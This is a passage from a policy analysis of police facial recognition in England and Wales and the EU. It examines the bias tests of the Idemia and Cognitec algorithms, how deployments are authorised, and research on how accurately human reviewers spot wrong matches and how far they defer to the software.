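Figures from street use can't easily replace such tests. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in a year are too few to compare groups. Even if two groups of equal size faced the same risk of a false alert, chance alone would split ten alerts seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time.

### The algorithm "without bias"

In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it had tested a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which it described as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". It did not name the algorithm or the test in the announcement, but it almost certainly meant software from the supplier Idemia, which it had chosen for a new national matching service. If so, the test was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers and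 the same kinds of photograph as the Cognitec test.

Idemia's scores run on a different scale. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051, and the lowest for a right person was 3,981. At any threshold between the two, the algorithm made no errors of either kind for anyone. It therefore met every standard of fairness at once, which only a perfect system can do.

Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, searches returned a wrong candidate for 9.1% of Black women's images and 3.2% of White women's. At 7,727, the algorithm missed 7.5% of Black people, 4.8% of White people and 2.6% of Asian people. So "without bias" describes the algorithm at certain settings, on these photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test was more careful, saying only that some settings produce no significant variation between groups.

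The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may be narrower in practice. A database 100 times larger will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest score for a wrong match, and blurred images will lower the lowest score for a correct one. The testers also found the gap in the same data they used to report perfect accuracy. A regulator should fix the threshold first and then test it on new faces.

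Finding no errors in a test is also less conclusive than it sounds. If n independent searches produce no false positives, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,914 searches, that would be 0.08%. But these searches were not independent, because they used about ten images each of only 401 people, 60 of whom were Black women. If some people are especially prone to false matches, finding no errors among 60 Black women is compatible with 5% of Black women being prone to them.

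Another problem is that a system passes more easily when the supplier tests fewer people, because the laboratory counts it as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. By that standard, the gap between 9.1% and 3.2% at the lower threshold passes, and so does the gap between Cognitec's 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women at 0.85. A regulator could reverse this incentive by requiring the supplier to show, with 95% confidence, that each group's rate is below the permitted maximum, so that a small test would fail for lack of evidence.

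Police would still be wrong to hold back the new algorithm until they had a perfect test, because it did far better than the old one on the same faces. But they might have improved sooner by updating the software they had. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version in the national database is several updates old, and that Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had "significantly minimized bias".

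Who sets the new threshold matters more than which supplier made the software. The Home Office said it would recommend settings based on the laboratory's evidence, but police could consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". This would allow police to repeat what they did in 2024.

### Whether reviewers correct the software's bias

The Home Office relies mainly on human review of every candidate match to address the bias in the current algorithm, and the police reissued their guidance on this review in response to the test. Review would make the results fairer if reviewers removed enough of the errors affecting the groups for which the software performs worst, but there is reason to doubt that they do.

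People generally recognise faces of their own ethnic group better than others. In 2001 the psychologists Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined the results of 39 research articles and found that people were 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen before if it belonged to another group. Those experiments tested memory, which a reviewer with two pictures side by side doesn't need. But in 2011 Ahmed Megreya, David White and Mike Burton had British and Egyptian volunteers match photographs shown together, and both did worse on the other group's faces. Familiarity is the usual explanation, so the effect should vary with where reviewers grew up and whom they know.

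Most British police officers are white, and the software makes most of its errors about people who are not. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 people in 10,000 from group B and 2 from group A, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors about group B and 90% of those about group A. That leaves 3 wrong matches in group B and 0.2 in group A. Review has cut the gap from 8 people to 2.8, but a member of group B was 5 times as likely to suffer a wrong match before review and is 15 times as likely after it. If c is the share of errors that reviewers catch,

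ratio after review = ratio before review × (1 − c for group B) / (1 − c for group A)

Review therefore reduces the number of people harmed in every group as long as reviewers catch some errors in each, but it reduces the ratio of errors between groups only if they catch a larger share of the errors about the group that suffers more of them. This could happen if the software gives high scores to pairs of Black women who look quite different to a reviewer used to seeing Black women's faces. That reviewer might reject nearly all of those matches.

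The laboratory's tests can't show which is true for British police, because they left out operators' decisions. A regulator could easily find out by giving operators a set of false candidates from each group, without warning, and counting how many they accept. Until someone does this, an approver should judge the software as if human review did nothing to even out the errors. The police inspectorate's November 2026 report gives this caution some support, finding that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often and that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

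### Equal errors and unequal scanning

Police can also expose one group to more false alerts than another, even when the software is equally accurate for both. Suppose a camera system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 scans in each of two groups of 10,000 people. If police put the cameras on one group's high street, so that its members pass them 20 times a year and the other group's members only twice, the first group will get about 20 false alerts a year and the second about 2. Accuracy tests would not reveal this difference, because the error rate per scan is the same for both groups.

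South Wales Police may provide a real example. In 2025 its officers used a mobile app to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the area's population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The app uses NeoFace, the family of algorithms that passed the laboratory's 2023 test at a threshold of 0.6.

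The scans also look disproportionate when compared with arrests, which may be a better comparison than population because police scan people mostly on suspicion of a crime. Ethnic minority people were only 11% of those the police arrested in the area. Arrests are an imperfect standard too, because they partly reflect whom officers choose to stop. The numbers are small, at about 65 people, and officers may have had good reasons in each case. The force acknowledged that the figures raised concerns and is reviewing its approach.

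Retrospective searches have a similar problem, because the database consists of people the police have arrested. In the arrest figures the National Physical Laboratory used, Black people account for almost 10% of arrests, against 4% of the population of England and Wales. They are therefore more likely to be in the database, and so more likely to be falsely matched, even by an algorithm with equal error rates.

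The laboratory also calculated who would wrongly be listed first if the people in police search images had the same demographic mix as those arrest figures, using a threshold of 0.70 and its own evenly balanced database. Black women would be 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list. For Asian men, the figures would be 7% and 27%, and for White men, 69% and 29%. When the testers searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women were 37% of the wrong people. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

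An approver can't correct this by demanding better software, but it could require forces to record the ethnicity of the people they scan with a phone, and to publish where they put cameras and who is on their watchlists. Recording ethnicity is harder with live cameras, because the police don't know who most passers-by are, but they could check the places they choose against census data. Outsiders often have to seek out such figures themselves, as Big Brother Watch did when it obtained the South Wales data through a freedom of information request.

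## Authorisation of a single deployment or search

Police can scan the wrong crowd for a poor reason even with well-tested software that Parliament has permitted. Someone therefore has to decide whether they may use a camera on a particular street and day, or search a database for a particular face. In England and Wales, as in the EU, that person must judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate.

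A use is necessary if police have a legitimate aim that they can't reasonably achieve by less intrusive means. It is proportionate if the expected benefit justifies the effect on everyone concerned, including people police aren't looking for. Liberty told the Home Office that a tool can be useful without being necessary. It cited *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification.

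In its 2025 consultation, the Home Office listed factors to consider, such as the seriousness of the harm, the number of people affected and whether somebody originally supplied a photograph for another purpose, but it did not explain how to weigh them.

### One imagined deployment

Suppose a man has robbed three people at knifepoint outside a suburban railway station, each time on a Friday evening. Police know his name and have a good photograph, but he no longer lives at his last known address. They ask to put a live facial recognition camera outside the station next Friday from 5 p.m. to 11 p.m., when they expect 20,000 people to pass.

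The place has a clear connection with the crime, but the authoriser should still ask exactly where the camera would stand. If it covers the only route to a hospital, patients can't avoid it. Liberty argues that people expect more privacy near hospitals, schools and places of worship. Moving the camera to another exit might make little difference to the police.

Whether the deployment is necessary depends on the alternatives. Detectives could visit the man's relatives, ask his phone company where his phone is, or send plain-clothes officers to the station with his photograph. Phone records would reveal far more about him than a face scan, but they would intrude on one suspect instead of 20,000 passers-by. If police have tried none of these, the authoriser should tell them to try.

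If the other methods fail, the authoriser can estimate what the camera would add. Suppose the man has a 30% chance of coming and, if he comes, the camera would detect him 90% of the time and plain-clothes officers would spot him half the time. The camera then has a 27% chance of finding him and the officers have a 15% chance, so the authoriser is weighing a gain of 12 percentage points against 20,000 scans. Over many such evenings, police would scan about 167,000 people for each extra robber they caught. The arithmetic would be the same whatever the man had done, but some authorisers would accept that many scans for a man who might stab somebody next time, and few would for one who had stolen razors from the station shop.

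The watchlist could contain only the robber, or police could add their usual list of about 17,000 people. With the usual list, they would arrest about nine people if the arrest rate were the same as on Kensington Park Road. The deployment would look much more productive, but most of those arrested would have no connection with the robberies that were the reason for choosing the station. An authoriser who counts only arrests will prefer the longer list. It would be better to require a separate reason for each category of people on it.

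### A senior officer

In England and Wales, a superintendent normally makes this decision. An inspector who makes it in an emergency must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, but the guidance sets no deadline in hours.

London's Metropolitan Police add their own rules. The force may use live facial recognition only in hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as major events, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Every deployment also needs a proportionality assessment. The location of the imagined deployment would probably qualify as a crime hotspot.

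Shaun Thompson, whom the force had wrongly stopped, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued in court that these rules let officers choose almost any crowded part of London. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) decided in April that the policy did not give officers so much discretion that its scope depended on their will rather than on the law. The policy allows police to draw on "operational experience" when they identify a crime hotspot, but the judges took this to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience rather than one officer's hunch.

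The police respond to critics that choosing a hotspot takes specialist knowledge. The judges agreed, adding that such knowledge helps prevent both arbitrary and rigid decisions. A superintendent can also decide quickly and cancel a deployment if the intelligence changes.

The ruling supports the police less than it may seem to. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the benefits of scanning London's crowds justify the intrusion. It also refused to consider a professor's analysis of how much of the city the policy covered, because the analysis did not help settle the legal question. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argued that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that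 the claimants planned to appeal.

Detailed rules can stop a superintendent from acting on a whim, but they don't make the superintendent independent. The superintendent works for the force that bought the cameras, wants the arrests and would be embarrassed if the technology looked like a waste of money.

Judging by the watchlists, authorisers do not tailor deployments much. Liberty found that every Metropolitan Police deployment in 2025 used a list of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation between districts as far apart as Woolwich and Wembley, though the force could reply that wanted people travel around London. Checking 17,000 names at five seconds each would take a superintendent almost 24 hours, so in practice the superintendent approves the criteria for the list rather than the people on it. Liberty also cited an investigation that found hundreds of children, some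 as young as 12, on police watchlists. Police could not say exactly how many there were or why they were listed.

### Immigration enforcement

The Home Office also uses live facial recognition itself. Early in 2026, its *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* allowed Immigration Enforcement officers to deploy the technology at specified ports to look for people who had returned in breach of a deportation order or were wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. The department's *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* relied on implied powers from the Immigration Act 1971. Its operating procedure, *IE LFR SOP V1.0*, covers both the officers who authorise deployments and those who run them.

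In October 2026 the Home Office published new rules. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported that they included safeguards for watchlists, accuracy thresholds and provisions for working with the police. The documents also described using the cameras for administrative enforcement, according to *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026). Administrative enforcement can end in someone's removal from the country without a criminal prosecution. By November the department was considering deployments at transport hubs and public events, according to *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

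This expansion changes the proportionality assessment, even if the software and its accuracy stay the same. Scanning a public event for someone whose visa has expired affects many more people than scanning a port for someone who has defied a deportation order. People at the event don't expect an identity check, as travellers do, and the breach is less serious. A department under political pressure to remove more people should not be the only judge of whether such a search is acceptable.

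Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. An officer comparing the two faces would not notice such an error, because the faces would match. The authoriser could reduce this risk by requiring staff to check every listed person's status shortly before each deployment.

### An independent body

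The 2025 consultation asked when police should need permission from an independent body. Liberty said they should need it for every live deployment. Statewatch wanted a ban on live use, but said that if Parliament allowed exceptions, an independent body should be able to refuse any request. Gikay wanted independent permission only for specified deployments, in addition to a senior officer's authorisation.

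Liberty's proposal for live use seems workable. If forces together made 2,000 requests a year and a specialist spent two hours on each, three full-time staff could handle them. Retrospective searches are much more numerous, and spending ten minutes on each of last year's 291,341 would take nearly 49,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time staff. Liberty accepts that independent authorisation is not feasible for these searches, and would instead limit them to offences serious enough for police to keep a suspect's DNA. An officer who wants to scan a stranger's face with a phone can't wait for an outside decision, so the law has to set the grounds in advance.

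British law already requires outside authorisation for some secret surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, particularly intrusive warrants need the approval of both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, who considers whether investigators could reasonably get the information in another way. A facial recognition authoriser could consider the same question. A single national body would also see requests from every force, which might reduce the differences in practice between forces that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has observed.

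Police searches of passport and immigration photographs already involve a second organisation, because Home Office staff run them. The staff must be satisfied that the search is likely to work, that police have exhausted reasonable and less intrusive alternatives, and that the purpose is to deal with serious crime, protect national security or save life. These are good tests, but the Home Office is hardly independent, since it is the ministry responsible for the police. The consultation raised the possibility of letting police systems search these databases directly, which would remove even this check unless Parliament replaced it.

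The Home Office did not mention independent authorisation when it announced its plans in November 2026. Its planned test would require officers to believe that wanted people *could* be in the area. This is a low standard, because on most days a wanted person could be at any large station.

### A judge or independent authority under the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets each member state allow three exceptions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The first covers searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second covers action against an imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third covers searches for suspects and offenders in listed crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum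 sentence is at least four years. The ban remains complete in any country that passes no law permitting these exceptions.

Where national law does permit live use, the procedure has several stages:

1. Police assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.
2. They send a reasoned request to a judge or an independent administrative authority.
3. The judge or authority decides, on objective evidence, whether the use is necessary and proportionate. The decision is binding.
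4. Any authorisation limits the time, the place and the people sought. *Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary of the rules, calls these "temporal, geographic, and personal limitations".
5. Police notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use.

Each use needs its own "express and specific authorisation", according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, so police can't obtain one permit for a year of deployments. In an urgent case they may start without authorisation, but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* requires them to stop using the system immediately and delete the data and results. A six-hour deployment could therefore end 18 hours before the deadline for requesting authorisation, and deleting the results would not undo any police stops already made.

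These rules on live use have applied since February 2025. The Act has looser rules for searches of recorded images. Police who want to search for a particular suspect or convicted offender must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need permission for the initial identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. For example, a detective could search a database for the unknown man in a shop's recording without permission, but would need it to trace him through weeks of footage from other cameras.

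This distinction makes sense, because tracing someone reveals where they went and whom they met. But British police mainly use the Police National Database to identify unknown people in crime footage, so copying the EU's rule would probably leave most British searches without outside authorisation. Police in the EU don't have to follow the rule yet, because negotiators agreed to postpone it, along with other requirements, until December 2027.

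Two American states, Washington and Massachusetts, passed laws in 2020 that require court approval for different uses of facial recognition. Washington requires a warrant for live identification or persistent tracking, except in emergencies or under a separate court order for finding missing people. Massachusetts requires police to get a court order before searching still images, but they only have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation, which is easier than showing probable cause.

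| Use | Who decides | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Live use, England and Wales | Superintendent | An inspector may authorise it, and a superintendent decides as soon as practicable whether it continues |
| Live use, EU | Judge or independent authority | Police may start, but must request permission within 24 hours |
| Searching recordings for a known suspect, EU | Judge or administrative authority | Police may start, but must request permission within 48 hours |
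| Live identification or tracking, Washington State | Judge | Police need no warrant |
| Search with a still image, Massachusetts | Judge | Police need no order |

Warrants work best when police are searching for one person, such as a knife robbery suspect, because a judge has time to examine the evidence. A judge could not examine 17,000 cases before a Friday evening deployment, so requiring a judge's permission would push police towards shorter watchlists. That may be the requirement's most useful effect.

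### A protest, a missing child and a permanent camera

Authorisation by a senior officer is least suitable for a protest, especially if people are protesting against the police. The Home Office suggested that scanning people before a protest might be justified if it helped to keep the event safe. Liberty opposes any use at protests. It cites a 2019 survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel, in which 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where they knew police were using live facial recognition. Survey answers don't always match behaviour, but an authoriser can easily underestimate how many people are deterred because nobody can count the protesters who stayed at home.

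The High Court gave weight to the Metropolitan Police's duty to consider this deterrent effect. A judge would assess it better than a superintendent, but Parliament could protect protesters more reliably by banning live use at protests except against an imminent threat to life. Searching for one man filmed beating somebody is easier to justify, provided the permission covers only his face. Without that limit, police could later identify everybody else in the footage, which Statewatch says they may keep for between 31 days and 50 years.

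A missing child is almost the opposite case, because the watchlist has one name, the potential harm is grave and an hour's delay could be disastrous. An inspector should be able to start at once, and an independent authoriser could examine the decision the same day. For a missing adult, the authoriser should also ask whether the person wants to be found, because a woman who has fled a violent husband, for example, may be safer if the police don't tell him where she is.

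A permanent street camera is not urgent, so police have time to seek authorisation. It also affects the same people repeatedly. A commuter who passes one twice each working day for 26 weeks could be scanned 260 times, while a police van's visit might add only one or two scans. Someone who resembles a wanted person could trigger alerts week after week. An authoriser who judged each day separately might never notice these repeated scans or alerts.

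Croydon's fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. This is good evidence that the cameras helped police find suspects. The reported 10.5% fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they prevented crime, because there was no comparison area. If crime fell by 8% in similar places without cameras, the cameras could explain at most 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall, assuming nothing else differed. Police also tend to choose places after a bad year, and crime there often falls back towards its usual level anyway. Extra patrols may have reduced crime too, and some offenders may have moved a few streets away.

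Crime figures can also change by chance, especially for less common offences. If the 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls had been a fall from 100 offences to 79, random variation alone would produce a change at least as large, up or down, in about one comparison in nine. Anyone deciding whether to renew permission for a permanent camera should ask for the actual counts, figures from comparable areas and crime rates in the surrounding streets. The permission should expire after a few months, so that police have to produce this evidence to get it renewed.

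### Refusals and emergencies

A common objection to having judges authorise surveillance is that they approve almost everything. There seem to be no published refusal rates for live facial recognition, but American judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps in 2015 and refused none of the reported applications, according to the US federal courts' annual report. Judges normally hear only from the police in such cases, so nobody challenges a weak claim about the alternatives.

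As with city councils, the refusal rate may be low partly because police dropped or narrowed some requests, but a low rate gives the public little reason to trust the process. Statewatch wants the independent body to publish the number of requests and decisions each year, and the AI Act requires national authorities to report similar figures to the European Commission.

Authorisers could learn more by comparing police predictions with results. Suppose police make 50 separate requests and each time estimate a 30% chance that the suspect will appear. If the predictions are right and the cameras detect 90% of suspects who pass, police should find about 13 or 14 of the suspects. If they find only two, the authoriser should stop believing the predictions. A lawyer who argued the public's side in difficult cases would also help, though this would be too slow when police are searching for a missing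 child.

Urgent exceptions can become routine because an officer who calls a deployment urgent can begin without waiting for permission. The AI Act allows this only when getting permission first is "effectively and objectively impossible", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. A carnival or football match scheduled months ahead would almost never meet this test, although a bomb threat on the day might. British guidance would be stronger with a fixed deadline and a published count of urgent deployments. If a force called a third of its deployments urgent, the authoriser could ask when police learned of each threat and when they switched on the camera.

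## How well people detect a wrong match

A match reviewer has to decide whether the man in the live image is the wanted man shown beside him on the screen, usually without having met either. Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph but are much worse at comparing strangers. Their skill with familiar faces may make them overconfident about unfamiliar ones.

The value of review depends on the share of wrong matches that reviewers accept and the share of correct matches that they reject. A reviewer who rejected every match would never cause a wrongful stop, but would make the system useless to the police.

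### Passport officers at their desks

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested thirty officers at Sydney's passport office, who compare faces for a living. Students came to their desks one at a time, and for each student a laptop displayed a photograph for ten seconds, either of the student or of someone who looked like them. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

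Their real work is harder than the test in some ways. The genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old, while a passport photograph may be nearly ten years old. The researchers chose each lookalike from only 17 students of the same sex, and a determined fraudster could find a closer one.

Officers who had done the job for more than 20 years were no more accurate than recent recruits. In a later test with pairs of photographs, officers took much longer than students over each decision but did about as well overall. On a standard face-matching test, they scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

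The researchers suggested that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. Police who review live alerts get slightly more feedback. When they accept an alert and stop someone, they usually learn within minutes whether they were right, but they never find out about the alerts they reject because the passer-by walks on.

Scores varied widely between individuals. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how well a particular officer on duty will do.

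### Picking a face from a list

In a retrospective search, the reviewer may have to compare one face with several candidates. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the version of this task that Australian passport staff do to catch people applying under a second name. The study used software from Cognitec, which also supplies the algorithm for Britain's Police National Database. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and listed the eight faces most like the applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant.

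Thirty-six students had to say whether the applicant was in each list and, if so, which face it was. They answered correctly for 45% of the adult lists. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been correct for 50%, but would never have caught a fraudster. The students did worse with teenagers (41%) and children (39%), whose faces change faster.

The researchers then gave the task to two groups of passport staff, with 18 seconds for each list.

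| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff checked about 60 such lists on an average working day but did no better than people who had never seen one. The examiners did about 20 percentage points better. They were about as likely as everyone else to overlook an applicant who was in the list, but much less likely to pick the wrong face. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill in a police search, because a wrong pick can make an innocent person a suspect. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the experiment can't show whether it came from training, talent or working together.

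The software itself makes the task harder. A database of a million people probably contains several who look very like the applicant, and the software is good at finding them. This may explain why participants judged 52% of lists correctly for non-white applicants and 48% for white ones, even though people usually do worse with faces from other ethnic groups. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had far more white faces in which to find a close lookalike. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that the make-up of a database can matter as much as the reviewer's familiarity with a group.

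### Stricter thresholds leave closer lookalikes

Edakoth and colleagues asked whether reviewers' errors also depend on the algorithm and its threshold. They used 2,290 good photographs of 2,087 people and four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of strangers. These four thresholds divided the false positives into three levels, and the researchers chose the three highest-scoring pairs at each level.

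They added three pairs of photographs of the same person. They chose pairs that scored just above the strictest threshold, so these were difficult too. An algorithm set to that threshold would have judged all 12 pairs correctly.

The reviewers were 801 volunteers, and the researchers did not train them to compare faces. Each rated the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. They did not see the algorithm's answers, so the results measure how well they could compare faces, unaffected by any tendency to defer to a machine.

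| Algorithm's error rate for pairs at this level | Strangers whom reviewers accepted as the same person | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers recognised 67% of the true pairs. The researchers counted an answer of "I am not sure" as a judgement that the people were different, as a cautious police force might.

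In Edakoth and colleagues' data, detection of false positives fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest level, or by about a seventh. Even then, untrained people caught about four in five of the algorithms' mistakes. In their discussion, Edakoth and colleagues correctly write that the share of false positives reviewers accepted more than doubled, but they also write, incorrectly, that detection fell by more than half.

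It would be a mistake for a force to loosen its threshold to make the reviewers' job easier, because more wrong matches would survive review. In a million comparisons of strangers, an algorithm set to an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 900 false positives at the lowest level, 90 at the middle one and 9 at the highest. At the rates in the table, reviewers would accept about 77, 9 and 2 of them. If the force tightened the threshold to one in 100,000, only the 9 at the highest level and perhaps one even closer lookalike would remain. The number of wrong matches surviving review would fall from almost 90 to two or three, although reviewers would accept a larger share of the false positives they saw.

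The choice of algorithm also seemed to matter. At the strictest level, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false positives from two algorithms and 29% from another. A buyer could not have predicted this from ordinary accuracy tests. However, each algorithm contributed only three pairs of strangers at each level. About 200 people judged each set, enough for a good estimate of how confusing those pairs were, but three pairs are too few for a good estimate of how confusing the algorithm's mistakes are in general.

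### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A reviewer can accept fewer wrong matches just by answering "different" more often. Edakoth and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate this tendency from the ability to tell faces apart, with one number for each.

Suppose each pair of photographs gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression of likeness. Pairs showing the same person give a stronger impression on average than pairs showing different people, but the two ranges overlap, much as the software's scores do. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. The criterion, c, is the strength of impression at which the reviewer starts to answer "same", measured from the midpoint between the averages. A reviewer with a positive c is biased towards answering "different".

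If H is the share of true pairs that reviewers accept and F the share of strangers they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. At the strictest level, H is 0.67 and F is 0.21. Their z values are 0.44 and −0.81, so d′ is about 1.25 and c about 0.18, the same as the published figures apart from rounding. With that sensitivity and no leaning either way, a reviewer would be right about 73% of the time. With the 1.81 from the lowest level, it would be 82%.

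The criterion involves a trade-off, like the software's threshold. If reviewers at the strictest level became cautious enough to accept only 5% of strangers, they would recognise only about 34% of true pairs. They could improve both figures at once only by getting better at comparing faces.

Edakoth and colleagues interpret the lower c at the strictest level as a weaker tendency to answer "different". But the reviewers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which level each came from, so they had no obvious reason to apply a different standard. The researchers also used the same 67% for true pairs at all three levels. A simpler explanation is that the reviewers' standard stayed the same while the strangers looked more alike, which lowers c by moving the midpoint from which it is measured.

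### How the software's answer changes people's judgement

Police who review a live alert already know that the software has reported a match. This may lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little independent scrutiny.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers, excluding 33 who made mistakes about pairs of celebrities. Some of the rest compared 12 pairs of faces without help. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed the label came from either a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

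| Label | Strangers accepted as the same person | True pairs recognised | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels moved the criterion but did not clearly affect sensitivity. People apparently examined the faces as well as before, but needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label was also "same". The labels had the same effect whether people thought a computer or a person had supplied them, although more people said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. A colleague in the control room may therefore sway an officer in the street just as easily as the software does.

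The labels had a modest effect, perhaps because they were useless and some volunteers noticed. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) used labels that were right three times as often as they were wrong. In their first experiment, they told 30 students to ignore the labels. The students still recognised 61% of pairs showing different people when the label was "same", against 69% when it was "different". In the second experiment, they told another 30 students to check the labels carefully, and the gap grew to 48% with the wrong label against 70% with the right one.

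In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first built up the students' trust by showing them no wrong labels for two-thirds of the session. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on pairs of photos of two different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. That figure is very rough because each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label, for a total of 30 answers. It is still worrying because a police operator who has seen dozens of correct alerts in a row is in much the same position.

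### People with a system that is usually right

Reviewers can also trust a good system too little. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with answers from a simulated system. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 95% of the time. People scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with help, but they could have scored 95% by copying all of the system's answers.

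The system made two mistakes in the 40 pairs. The published averages imply that participants judged about 1.1 of those two pairs correctly but overturned about 2.6 of the system's 38 correct answers. The 130 people who said they trusted the system gained more from its help but were worse at spotting its mistakes. Their average score on the two pairs it got wrong fell from 1.55 without seeing its answers to 1.06 when they saw them. Among the 30 who did not trust it, the average fell from 1.57 to 1.33.

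Fifteen people judged all 40 pairs correctly with the system's help, so some people can use such a system without being misled by it. On their own, they had scored 86%, which was above average. A few of them may have been lucky, because the system made only two errors for them to correct.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge whether faces matched, then showed them the system's answer and let them change their own. The faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds and did not reappear before the final answer. People were right 65.3% of the time at first and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer, while the system alone was right 92.3% of the time.

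People changed a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and a right answer to its wrong one 138 times. They kept roughly half of their wrong answers after seeing the right one. When the system was wrong, people switched from right to wrong in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in only 7% of cases where they had felt certain.

People who saw the faces for two seconds changed their answers more often than those who saw them for ten, which matters for live alerts. They did not accept significantly more of the system's mistakes, but the experiment included only two mistakes at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

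These two studies don't show that police would make fewer wrongful stops without reviewers. Participants could overturn the system's correct "different" answers as well as its correct "same" answers. An operator who reviews live alerts sees only faces the software has already matched, so they can reject a wanted person but can't add a wrong match. With a candidate list, the software only ranks the faces, so the reviewer may choose the wrong one.

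Rob Jenkins, one of the psychologists who tested the Sydney passport officers, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in April 2022 that he supported having a human safeguard because people can notice egregious errors. But he warned that people will also introduce errors of their own if they have the final say (openparliament.ca, 2022).

### Police reviewers in London

Unlike laboratory volunteers, police officers may have to judge a match while the suspect walks away. For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), researchers sat in the control rooms during six trial deployments between June 2018 and February 2019 and counted 42 alerts that officers could have acted on.

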